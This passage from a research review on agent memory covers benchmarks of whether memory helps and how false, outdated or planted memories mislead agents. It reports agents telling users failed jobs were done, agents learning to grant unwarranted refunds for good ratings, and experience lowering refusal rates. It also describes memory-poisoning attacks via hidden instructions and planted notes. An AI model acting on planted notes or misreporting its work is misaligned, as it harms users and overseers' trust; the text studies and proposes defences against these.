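A fixed rule needs little computation beyond an occasional model call to write a summary. When the model decides, the harness has to describe the tools in the prompt, and each memory operation uses output tokens. Changing the context can also add computation, because services that run models usually store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it on the next call only if that text is the same. If the model condenses a passage in the middle, the service has to process everything after it again, including text that hasn't changed. Devoto and colleagues built a prototype that also reuses the computation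 for this later text. With Qwen3.6 27B, it saved 4% to 15% of the prompt processing per request, with no measurable effect on accuracy.

A trained policy takes a lot of work up front, because the developer needs tasks they can score and many attempts at each. A developer who switches to another model would probably have to train the policy again.

With a fixed rule, a developer knows when the harness will act but not what a summary will leave out. When the model decides, the developer can't be sure of the timing either, since Devoto and colleagues' models used the same tools very differently under the same instructions. Training can make a model use its tools more, as it did for AgeMem, but Yu and colleagues note that they have not yet tested their models in long conversations or with real users.

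Files are the easiest form of memory to inspect. Wu and colleagues needed only the files, not access to the model, to trace how their agents' beliefs formed and changed. With a trained policy, a person can still read each tool call and entry, but the reason the model saved one fact and ignored another lies in its weights.

An agent can combine different kinds of control. In MemGPT, the harness removes old messages by rule, and the model chooses what to save before they are removed. This arrangement is sensible for most agents. The harness can keep the full transcript outside the context window and compact the context at a fixed threshold, while the model writes down anything it expects to need. If the summary and the notes both omit the allergy, the agent can still search the transcript.

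### Changing and deleting memories since 2023

In 2023, Sumers and colleagues called modifying and deleting memories understudied. Both are now common features of systems such as Mem0 and Anthropic's memory tool, and AgeMem and Memory-R1 train models to do them.

Agents still delete very little. Before training, the two models in AgeMem's test deleted almost nothing on HotpotQA. After training, the 7B model deleted an entry about once every 12 questions, and the 4B model about once every five. This increase may not reflect better judgement, because the reward includes a bonus for any update or deletion, whether or not it improved the store. Wu and colleagues' agents never revised their notes. They added corrections below the old claims, and in the Opus 5 runs the notes grew to more than 1.3 megabytes per run.

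There are good reasons to be cautious about deleting memories. According to *Leto* (2026), an unhelpful note only takes up storage, while a missing detail harms every later request that depends on it. Unhelpful notes do more harm than that because they compete with useful ones in every search, but losing a detail is usually harder to undo. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) compares the problem to managing a computer's cache, where the best item to remove depends on what the computer will need next. Memories are harder to manage than cached data because they can depend on each other, so deleting one may undermine another. If the record of Priya's allergy turns out to be a mistake, the agent should also drop its conclusion that the team can't eat at a certain restaurant. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a program with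 rules that withdraw anything that depended on a forgotten input, but its only evidence is a single demonstration.

NVIDIA's harness avoids part of the problem by moving condensed text to an archive. GPT-6.1 Sol, which condensed its context more heavily than the other models, went back to the archived text after 19% of its compactions. If the harness had deleted that text, the model would have had to find the information again or do without it.

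## Does memory make agents better at later tasks?

Writing and searching notes uses model calls and space in the context window, so it is only worthwhile if the agent does better with the notes than without them. A rising score doesn't prove that the notes helped, because the later tasks may be easier or the model may have known how to do them all along.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a control run, in which the same agent does the same tasks in the same order but has its memory wiped before each one. The difference in performance between the run with memory and the control is the effect of memory.

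The test should also repeat tasks in altered form. An agent that boils water twice in the same kitchen can repeat its old commands without having learned anything about heating. If the second kitchen has a broken stove, the agent needs a more general lesson. Finally, the test should include tasks the agent has never seen, to separate remembering how to do a job from getting better at new ones.

The order of the tasks can also affect the result. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which supplied the database task in Anthropic's note-taking study, therefore averages five runs of each task, and the order may differ between runs.

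Tests of recall measure something narrower. LongMemEval, for example, asks questions about conversations recorded in advance, and the agent has no work to do with the answers. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, built a test system at Apple that shows how far recall and useful memory can diverge. They split LongMemEval's conversations into sessions on consecutive simulated days and stopped the agent between sessions, so it could answer only from what it had saved. They also ran the same agents on MetaClaw, a simulation of 30 workdays in which procedural rules from earlier sessions help with later requests. These are the percentages of questions or requests that two of the models got right:

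| Model and memory | LongMemEval (recall) | MetaClaw (work) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, Claude Code's own memory | 85 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, Hermes's own memory | 66 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, Hermes with Hindsight added | 77 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Code's own memory | 91 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hermes's own memory | 51 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hermes with Hindsight added | 74 | 68.8 |

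With GLM, the setups rank in the same order on both tests, but with DeepSeek the order reverses from one test to the other. Hermes's built-in memory is small and rejects new facts once it is full. This is a serious handicap on a test about scattered details, but it matters much less when a few rules cover most of the work.

### Puzzles that come back

*Continual-ARC*, from November 2026, meets all these requirements except varying the order. It uses ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. Each rule counts as a task. For each puzzle, the agent gets an input grid and must produce the output. A program generates new puzzles for each rule, so the agent can't solve one by repeating an old answer.

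The agent can submit a grid and find out only whether it is right, or ask for a demonstration, which is another input grid with its correct output. The penalty is one point for each wrong answer or demonstration, with a limit of eight of each. The penalty for an unsolved puzzle is the full 16 points.

The agent works through a stream of 200 puzzles, eight from each of 25 tasks. About four tasks are active at a time. A task usually comes up about three times, disappears for about thirty puzzles, and then returns. The agent sees a label for each task, so it doesn't have to recognise a returning task by itself, as it often would in real work.

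The researchers define the share learned as

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

where $U$ is the average share of the budget that the agent spends, $U_0$ is what the same agent spends with its memory wiped before every puzzle, and $U^*$ is what it would spend with perfect memory. Perfect memory pays the normal price the first time a task appears and nothing after that.

Suppose an agent whose memory has been wiped uses three points on each of a task's eight puzzles, or 24 in total. With perfect memory, it would use three in total. An agent that uses three points on each of the first two puzzles and one on each of the other six uses 12, so it has learned $(24-12)/(24-3) \approx 57\%$ of what it could have.

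After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it 100 new puzzles from the 25 tasks it has seen, then 100 from tasks it has never seen. They measure how much less of the budget the agent uses than a version with its memory wiped.

### What the agents stored without being told

The researchers compared ordinary agents with two simple programs. One just keeps every demonstration the model has paid for and shows it again, free, whenever the task returns. The other also asks the model to write a Python program for each task, stores the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it first on the next visit. The agents ran mainly in a harness called prime-agent. These are the savings on new puzzles from tasks the agents had already met:

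| Memory | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saved demonstrations | 37% | 44% |
| Saved programs | 65% | 81% |
| prime-agent with its normal instructions | −1% | 25% |
| prime-agent, told to save anything useful | 2% | 26% |
| prime-agent, told to keep a checked program for each task | 3% | 74% |

GLM's 25% saving is an average over three runs, and the saving was only 12% in the run reported in the paper's main results. By either figure, the agent did worse than a program that stores examples without understanding them.

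GLM had written a rule in words for every task, but prime-agent showed it the right rule only about a quarter of the time when GLM returned to a task. Even after GLM had seen every task, it used 13.6% of the budget per solved puzzle, compared with 17.5% for the version whose memory was wiped.

The researchers also tested GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses and found no measurable savings in any of them. None of the harnesses kept the demonstrations it had paid for, and each failed differently. prime-agent's prompt explained that a note carries into later sessions only if the model marks it as global, but the model never marked one. hermes-agent loaded its skills every time a task returned, but they contained general advice that made no difference. openclaw has to promote a memory before later sessions can use it, and it never promoted one.

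Asking the agents to save generously after every puzzle helped in one case. GPT-6 Luna's saving in prime-agent rose to 42%, but in the other two harnesses the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

### One checked program for each task

The researchers then told the agents to write a Python program for each task, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it. GPT-6 Luna now saved between 62% and 72%, depending on the harness, close to what GLM saved with the same instructions. So the harnesses could store and reload something useful, and the models could write it, but the models hadn't identified programs as the thing to store without being told.

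These instructions also contained most of the solution, because they describe the method of the stronger of the two simple programs. The result therefore doesn't show that agents can learn well unaided. A program also suits these puzzles unusually well, since each rule is exact and can be checked against the demonstrations. An agent that handles customer complaints has fewer exact, testable lessons to learn.

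The smaller model, Qwen, gained almost nothing from the instructions, so in another test GLM played the whole stream and wrote notes for Qwen to use. GLM left more than 100 notes and files, but Qwen saved only 6%. Qwen saved 34% when both models got the detailed instructions, so a weak model may need help using good notes as well as writing them.

The harnesses may do better in other settings, because most runs used fairly small models and some of prime-agent's own skills failed to load.

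### Thirty workdays with ten models

In Jung and colleagues' office simulation, memory helped every time. They tested ten models, each with ten combinations of harness and memory, on the same 346 requests. Claude Code and Hermes each ran with memory turned off, with the harness's own memory, and with other systems added on top. These are the averages of their scores for the ten models:

| Memory | Claude Code | Hermes |
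|---|---|---|
| Turned off | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| The harness's own | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Own plus Mem0 | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Own plus Hindsight | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Own plus GBrain | 66.8% | not tested |

In all 70 comparisons, the agent with memory beat the same model and harness with memory turned off. Adding a second memory system gave a smaller and less certain gain. Jung and colleagues report that it lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, eight of them in Hermes. On average, it still added about six points in Claude Code, where the built-in memory was weaker on this test, and about one point in Hermes. They ran each combination only once, so gaps of a few points between memory systems could be due to chance.

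Even with memory turned off, the harness let the control agent search transcripts of earlier sessions. Gemini 3.7 Flash used this search tool for 7.6% of its tool calls, while no other model used it for more than 1.6%. Gemini scored 73.4% in Hermes without a memory system, which was higher than most of the other models scored with one. A searchable log may be nearly enough if the model uses it.

### Playing the same board game ten times

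Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure and complicated card game, to test how well agents learn from practice. The agent plays the opening part of the game repeatedly, can take notes, and can score up to 21 objectives. It knows that only its last playthroughs count.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that when EBR-bench came out in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert human completes. The agents barely explored. Before each playthrough they could build a new deck of cards, which can double the maximum score, but they kept choosing the same few types.

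Better notes would have solved only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the agents a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, the agents gained just 2 to 3.5 objectives. They knew they should avoid "fatigue", which uses up a player's cards and ends the day early, but kept taking on more of it than they needed to. A more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later helped more.

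In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI at first only checked whether scores rose from one playthrough to the next. It later added a control in which the agent gets two playthroughs instead of ten and has to score as well as it can straight away. The learning score is the ten-playthrough result minus the two-playthrough result. In July it was around zero or negative. By October, Epoch AI reported that several leading models gained two or three objectives from the extra practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting.

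Scores can also jump because of one discovery. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the test would measure whether models get better at the game as a whole.

Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This doesn't quite fit Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives, unless that gain depended on the setting. The comparison with humans is also rough. Epoch AI can't wipe a person's memory, so it measures their learning by subtracting their score on the first two playthroughs from their score on the last two. People who treat the early games as practice will seem to have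 learned more than they did.

The improvement since July is still striking, so negative results from even a few months ago may not apply to the newest models. Better notes may not account for all of the improvement, because the agent also carries a summary of its earlier play in its context. The agent plays the same part of the same game each time, so the test can't show whether its lessons would help with another game.

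### Tasks that depend on earlier ones

Sometimes an agent can't do a task without something it learned in the previous one. *MemoryArena* (2026) tests this with 4,850 subtasks, grouped into longer jobs that span several sessions, such as planning a group trip or working through a problem in formal mathematics. The leading memory methods had low success rates.

*Harness the Memory* (2026) later tested several kinds of memory on two parts of this benchmark with Qwen3-8B, a small model. With the benchmark's own keyword-search memory, the agent completed 6 of the 40 mathematics tasks (15%). In travel planning, scores were so close to zero that the researchers used a more lenient measure, on which every method still scored between 2.6% and 4.0%.

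No memory system can help a model that can't plan the trip even when given all the right information, so scores this low don't show that the memories were bad. The test would be more informative with a stronger model, or with a control that gives the agent perfect notes, like Epoch AI's strategy guide.

AgentCL, which Shu and colleagues released in June 2026, gives agents sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks. It tests memory and whether agents can combine what they learned on different tasks, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). But *Continual-ARC* lists it among several benchmarks whose tasks appear only once or return unchanged. A good score on a task that returns unchanged could mean the agent remembered the answer.

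### Why the results conflict

Memory helped all ten models in the office simulation but almost none of the agents left to themselves on the ARC puzzles. One reason is that the office work has five procedural rules, which an agent can write down in a sentence each and apply repeatedly, whereas each ARC rule applies to only one task. A model that has an ARC rule described in words also still has to work out the output grid. Only a program that carries out the rule lets the agent solve the next puzzle with the same rule with almost no work.

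Lessons from one kind of task can also hurt performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Qwen3-Coder-Next several recurring families of code-repair tasks. In one version, the agent could use every saved skill on every task, and in the other, only the skills from the same family. Separating the families raised the average score by 0.063, on a scale where the agents scored around 0.7 to 0.8. The agent with separated skills also scored 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the agent with one shared memory did slightly worse than the one that learned nothing. The shared-memory agent had the same skills as the separated one but used them on the wrong tasks. Ke and colleagues saw a related problem when they gave agents more tools and skills than a task needed.

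Both weak and strong models may gain less from memory. A weak model may fail to write useful notes or to use the ones it has, as Qwen did on the ARC puzzles. A strong model may do well without notes. In Anthropic's study, the newest Claude models gained less from memory than Opus 5 because they already performed better without it.

The choice of success measure matters most for these strong models. GLM solved nearly every ARC puzzle, so counting solved puzzles would have shown almost no benefit from memory. Counting the wrong answers it gave and the demonstrations it needed along the way did show a benefit.

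The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether memory helps. GLM's memory in prime-agent looks modestly useful compared with the same agent with its memory wiped, but not worth the effort compared with the program that only saves demonstrations. A new memory system should have to beat both a wiped agent and the simplest memory that might work, which for many jobs is a plain log the agent can search.

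### Storing lessons in the model's weights

An agent can also learn by changing the model itself. The ARC researchers compared this with notes by training Qwen on its own attempts. While Qwen worked through the stream in prime-agent, GLM showed what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached, and Qwen learned to imitate it. The training changed only a small set of extra weights attached to the model. These are the savings on the two final tests:

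| What Qwen kept | Tasks it had met | Tasks it had never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| GLM's notes, with detailed instructions for both models | 34% | Nothing measurable |
| One saved program for each task | 65% | 3% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% |

Saved programs were best for repeated tasks, but only training helped much with new ones. A program that solves one task is no use for another, though the tasks share building blocks, such as moving shapes and filling cells, that an agent could have stored and combined. None of the agents did this, and GLM's savings on unseen tasks were too small to distinguish from chance, even when it wrote a program for every task.

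Qwen's training partly taught it to use the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen tasks in prime-agent and 31 in a simple loop without the harness's tools. After training, it solved between 47 and 52 in prime-agent, more than it had solved in the simple loop, so it had learned something about the puzzles too. Training on the work of two users, 50 tasks in total, raised the saving on unseen tasks to 40%, but training on four users and 100 tasks gave no further improvement.

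This doesn't show that agents can store what they learn in their weights on their own, because a stronger model corrected Qwen move by move. That is much richer feedback than a folder of notes provides. Attempts to train Qwen without a teacher, using reinforcement learning and a method in which the model learns from its own outputs, failed.

Jung and colleagues' results also favour training, though less clearly. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the first 20 days of the office simulation, again with a stronger model as teacher, and tested it on the last ten. Its score rose in all six combinations of harness and memory, but only three of the gains were statistically significant, and the final scores were still low, at 16% to 22%. The gains were about as large with memory turned off (7.6 and 10.1 points) as with it on (0.8 to 11.8), so the model's weights probably held much of what it learned.

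Training also changed the notes. In Hermes with Hindsight, the same model does the work and chooses which facts to save. After training, 40.6% of the saved facts mentioned one of the five procedural rules, up from 23.6%, and 19.6% came with an explanation of why they were worth saving, up from 1.1%. Developers can therefore train an agent to keep better notes, as Yu and colleagues did with AgeMem, and leave the facts of each job in files.

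A model that stores new lessons in its weights can lose earlier skills as it trains on one task after another. If it serves several people, something it learned from one user could reach another. *Continual-ARC* uses abstract puzzles with no personal data, so it doesn't measure the risk of such leaks. Shared notes can also leak information between users, but they are easier to correct.

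## What goes wrong when a stored memory is false, outdated or planted?

A wrong note can do damage every time an agent acts on it, whereas a wrong answer usually does damage only once. The agent's actions also leave new records, which can lead to more wrong notes. A wrong note is harder to notice than a detail lost in compaction, because nothing is visibly missing.

In an invented example, a household agent has a note that the stove is broken. A repairer fixes the stove, but nobody tells the agent. For the next ten evenings, the agent reads the note and heats its pots with a lighter. This is slow but works, so the harness saves ten successful attempts. The agent then reviews its records and writes a general lesson to heat things with a lighter in this house. The owner later finds and deletes the original note, but the ten records and the lesson remain. Because the agent never tries the stove,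 it never finds out that the stove works.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this process error reproduction. Deleting a bad note stops the agent from rereading it but doesn't change the records the agent produced while following it. Wang and colleagues found statistical associations between earlier and later lessons, which fit this account but don't prove that the first lessons caused the later errors.

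Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked at tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. They found 355 such failures across five memory systems. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each one with a run without memory and judged the cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| No link to memory | 171 |
| The stored item was wrong | 70 |
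| The agent misused a valid item | 45 |
| The item was valid but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent followed one item when memory held a better one | 28 |

About half of the failures had no visible link to memory, since agents vary from run to run. Among the rest, wrong items were the largest single cause, but the other three causes together produced more failures (114). *MemDev-Bench* (2026) found similar problems in coding agents. Some applied an old fix to the wrong part of a program or extended it further than the task required, and others kept following it after evidence contradicted it.

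### Facts that have gone out of date

Old facts can make an agent worse than one with no memory at all. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested this with streams of 160 tasks in which an agent learns which tool works for which kind of task. In one phase of 40 tasks, the right tool changes without notice. These are the success rates in that phase, averaged over 50 streams:

| Memory | Success rate |
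|---|---|
| Keeps every entry (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Keeps only the latest success of each kind | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clears itself after a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

With append-only memory, the old entry still matched each task perfectly, so the agent kept choosing the old tool. The agent without memory used its default choices and was right more often. Keeping only the latest success didn't help, because an entry changes only when the agent succeeds with a different tool, which rarely happens while the agent follows the old entry.

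TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies what the entry is about, and a value, which is the current claim. When a new result agrees with an entry under the same key, TEPA raises the entry's support count $s$, and when it disagrees, TEPA raises the conflict count $f$. The estimated chance that the entry still holds is

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because an entry with 20 successes needs 49 failures in a row to fall that far. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate drops below 0.34, once there are at least three results. Retired entries go to an archive. The agent no longer retrieves them, but people can inspect them and TEPA can reactivate them if new evidence supports them.

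TEPA's score of 0.950 amounts to about two failures in 40 tasks. These came mostly just after the change, before TEPA had enough evidence. When Zhou and colleagues removed the retirement step, the score fell to 0.211.

The experiment is much simpler than real work. Scripted programs made the decisions instead of a language model, and the keys were supplied in advance. With errors in 20% of the keys, TEPA's score fell to 0.777. In a test on changing user preferences, TEPA did no better overall than an agent without memory. Zhou and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer questions about facts that changed over time. TEPA scored 0.890, but so did a simple rule that keeps the latest value for each key. TEPA's extra machinery therefore seems most useful when nobody states the new fact and an agent has to infer the change from its own failures.

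Language models also rely on outdated experience. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave six models small calendar, task-list and mail services. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting. They then changed one detail without announcing it, such as renaming the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests", and set a similar task. The service still accepted requests that used the old field name but ignored that field, so the meeting had no participants.

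When the documentation didn't explain the changed detail, agents new to the service succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with up-to-date experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, new agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, but those with outdated experience in only 26% to 49%. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash noticed that a field was missing from the tool's definition and used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user the job was done.

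Success fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. A notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling the agent in its system prompt to check the documentation lowered success to 29%, while the same instruction in the request raised it to 99%. The instruction hardly helped when the documentation lacked the answer.

Having the agent read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch was more reliable. Success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it, though the agent needed more than twice as many model calls. These services were a hard case because they did not report the error. A service that rejected the old field would probably have prompted a correction.

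### Lessons drawn from luck

An agent can write a false lesson from an accurate record, because one result rarely shows which action caused it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how often a chance failure misleads an agent this way. In each of 256 invented tasks, a log shows that one of two tools worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log and chose a tool for the next run.

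Averaged over 11 models, the reader picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it had an irrelevant note instead. Qwen 3.8 Max picked it 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from tasks where the reader wasn't told in the log that failures were independent. There, a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken, so some of these choices were cautious rather than mistaken.

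The rate also depended on the instructions for writing lessons. It was 11.6% with the original instructions, which had one prompt for successes and another for failures. Adding a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered it to 7.5%. A single prompt for both outcomes, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

Lucky successes barely affected readers' choices in this study. After the worse tool happened to work, readers chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note, probably because the log made it clear which tool was better. Agents often have no such log. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot agent that practised putting a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successes, the success signal came while the robot was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed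 to be in place. The agent's memory included a recommendation to make the adjustment, with a caveat that its effect was unproven. The robot then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests, though the lesson may not have been the only reason.

*Hippo* (2026) gives a case where a right answer led to a bad lesson. One task asked which of a user's projects on a GitLab site had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". An early version of the system could see this answer when it wrote its lesson. The lesson was to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks where some projects did pass, the agent failed all eight attempts at each. A later version left out lucky successes and wrote its lesson without seeing the answer. This lesson explained how to sort the projects and check their stars, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. Because both changes were made together,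 we can't tell which one mattered.

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some agents that learn by writing notes in files did worse after 30 hours than new agents did. The researchers suspect that false beliefs caused the decline. One agent, for example, had noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many harmful lessons contained a valid rule that was too broad, and that narrowing the rule's scope could reduce the harm while keeping the benefit.

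### Planted entries

Many agents read text that strangers can write, such as web pages, emails and shared documents. If a page contains a false claim or a hidden instruction, the agent may save it as though it were something it had learned. The agent may then load it in later sessions, possibly with no sign of where it came from. This is called memory poisoning. The effects of an ordinary attempt to trick a chatbot typically end with the conversation, but a poisoned note can affect work weeks later. Nakayashiki also cites research on a subtler attack, in which the planted experiences are all correct but the agent generalises too far from them.

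The attack works only if the agent accepts the hostile material and later acts on it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a form of the first step in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They hid harmful code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into reusable tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.3%. When the prompt told the agent to assess each project's safety first, refusals rose to about 69% for the two models whose results they report. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting such code.

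Nakayashiki's study tested how models act on a planted note that told them to use the worse tool on every run and gave no reason. The note raised the rate of choosing that tool by an average of 13.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the increase came from four of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash (54.6 points) and Qwen 3.8 Max (51.4 points). Kimi K3 ignored the planted order, but it chose the worse tool 12.5% of the time after reading a lesson about a chance failure. A model that resists an order given without a reason may therefore still accept a false note that includes one.

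These results suggest that designers should limit what a poisoned note can do instead of relying on the model to recognise it. Even with the safety instruction, nearly a third of the harmful projects got through. The harness can record which notes came from outside text and keep them separate from the user's own instructions. It can also give them an expiry date, as the system in *Ask, Forget, Repair* does. For actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as a payment, the harness can show a person the source of the note behind the request and require their approval. It can also stop the agent from changing its own instructions and tools while reading untrusted material. These measures follow from how the attack works, but the two experiments don't test them.

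### Conduct that drifts with experience

Shao and colleagues also found that ordinary, useful experience can weaken an agent's safety behaviour. They used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B to run SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, on a standard set of software repairs for three rounds. They then gave the model requests for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests for which it produced harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%.

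The test covered only one model and one agent, and it doesn't show what in the strategies caused the change. A long, code-focused prompt might lower refusals regardless of the advice in it. When Shao and colleagues told the model to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, refusals rose to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

An agent can also learn to please people in ways that harm someone else. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then became much less safe. After granting an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and receiving a high rating, it came to associate refunds with good ratings. Safety was tested with only ten requests every ten rounds, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the logs support this explanation.

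Shao and colleagues then wrote 40 cases with past experiences that rewarded such shortcuts, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent whose past advice to relax had been well received told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no memory. The instruction to treat memories as references lowered this to 51.4%. The researchers designed these histories to provoke unsafe responses, so the rates don't predict how often such failures happen in practice. Invented histories can also understate a problem. When Xu and colleagues wrote a history in which the agent had checked its work, the models copied the checking too, and the harm from outdated experience fell by about four-fifths.

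### Is writing code riskier than taking notes?

Sumers and colleagues warned that letting an agent write to its own procedures is riskier than letting it take notes. Some of Shao and colleagues' results support this. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second. In one pair, the agent wrote a tool to unpack archives and then had to unpack one that might contain a file designed to land outside the chosen folder. A model judged 65.5% of the second tasks unsafe. In 34.5% the tool was flawed, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool carelessly. An agent that wrote a new tool every time would make some of the same mistakes, so these figures don't measure the added risk of reuse.

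Changes to a model's weights were hard to undo. Models trained on their own generated data became less safe, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

But text notes also did serious harm, both in SE-Agent's strategies and in the customer-service agent's memory of refunds. Neither agent changed its model's weights, so the read-only code that Sumers and colleagues gave their shopping assistant would not have stopped either problem. The more useful distinction may be between entries that describe the world and entries that tell the agent how to act, whether in code or in words. Entries that tell the agent how to act deserve a stricter check before the agent saves them. Code still carries an extra risk, because a program runs as written, while a model can at least reject a bad note.

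### Keeping the source of each lesson

A later reader can check a lesson only if the evidence behind it still exists. The agent playing *Pokémon* discovered that its location note was wrong only by comparing it with the transcript. Han and colleagues suggest storing a memory's time, source and scope along with the fact itself.

Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary and the full transcript of the attempt it came from. The agent starts with all the lessons and is prompted to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or came from a failed attempt. On eight test sets with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both the lessons and their linked sources.

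Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it had solved in most of its attempts without memory. It failed 9.7% of the time when rerun without memory, 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the sources as well, so even the lessons alone made it more consistent. The links to the sources halved the number of failures caused by wrong or inapplicable lessons, from 26 to 13.

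This works only if the agent uses the sources. Some of Nakayashiki's readers followed a misleading lesson even though they had the full log. WikiTrace's agent opened its sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

### Checking before storing

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared rules for what to store. Their three agents answered questions about health records, predicted a car's path and identified network attacks. They mostly used GPT-4o mini. All the rules started from the same small set of examples. These are the percentages of tasks completed correctly:

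| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that matched the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, because they imitated past attempts at similar tasks, including the wrong ones. They then stored their new errors too.

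The model's check was weak but still useful on health records. It approved about 1,780 attempts over 2,392 questions, but the agent answered only about 750 of the questions correctly, so more than half of the stored attempts must have been wrong. The agent still scored nearly twice as high as with the fixed examples. In driving, the agent did worse with the same kind of check than when it added nothing.

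The last row simulates human review by comparing each attempt with the known answer. This is a best case because a real reviewer would make mistakes and probably couldn't check every attempt. Reviewing only the entries that prescribe behaviour, as developers do with new skills in Microsoft's Skill Optimization system, would take less work.

### Expiry and rollback

Age alone is a poor sign that a fact has changed. In Zhou and colleagues' first test, when the correct tool changed, favouring recent entries scored about as well as keeping every entry. An expiry date is still reasonable for notes from untrusted sources.

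Rollback means returning the memory to an earlier state. This is easy for a single skill if the harness keeps old versions. Undoing a bad lesson is harder, because the agent may have acted on it many times and written new lessons from the results. Restoring a copy from before the error would work, but it would also remove everything useful the agent had learned since. A more precise repair requires a record of which notes were in the agent's context during each run, so that a person or program can find everything that might depend on the bad one.

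Wang and colleagues avoid much of this by not saving lessons. Their agent keeps only transcripts and results. For each new task, it either reads similar transcripts directly or has a model write advice from them, which it discards afterwards. Discarding the advice beat saving it in each of four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded in 54.7% of tasks when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it saved it. Bad advice can still affect later tasks through the transcripts, but the agent can't reread it directly.

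Saved lessons clearly helped in WikiTrace, but Lee and colleagues built that memory once, from attempts made without any memory, and then froze it, so one bad lesson couldn't produce another. Wang and colleagues' agents updated their memories over ten rounds, which gave errors time to spread. An agent that learns continually is closer to Wang and colleagues' agents, so it has more reason to keep its transcripts and treat its lessons as provisional.

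### Finding the step that failed

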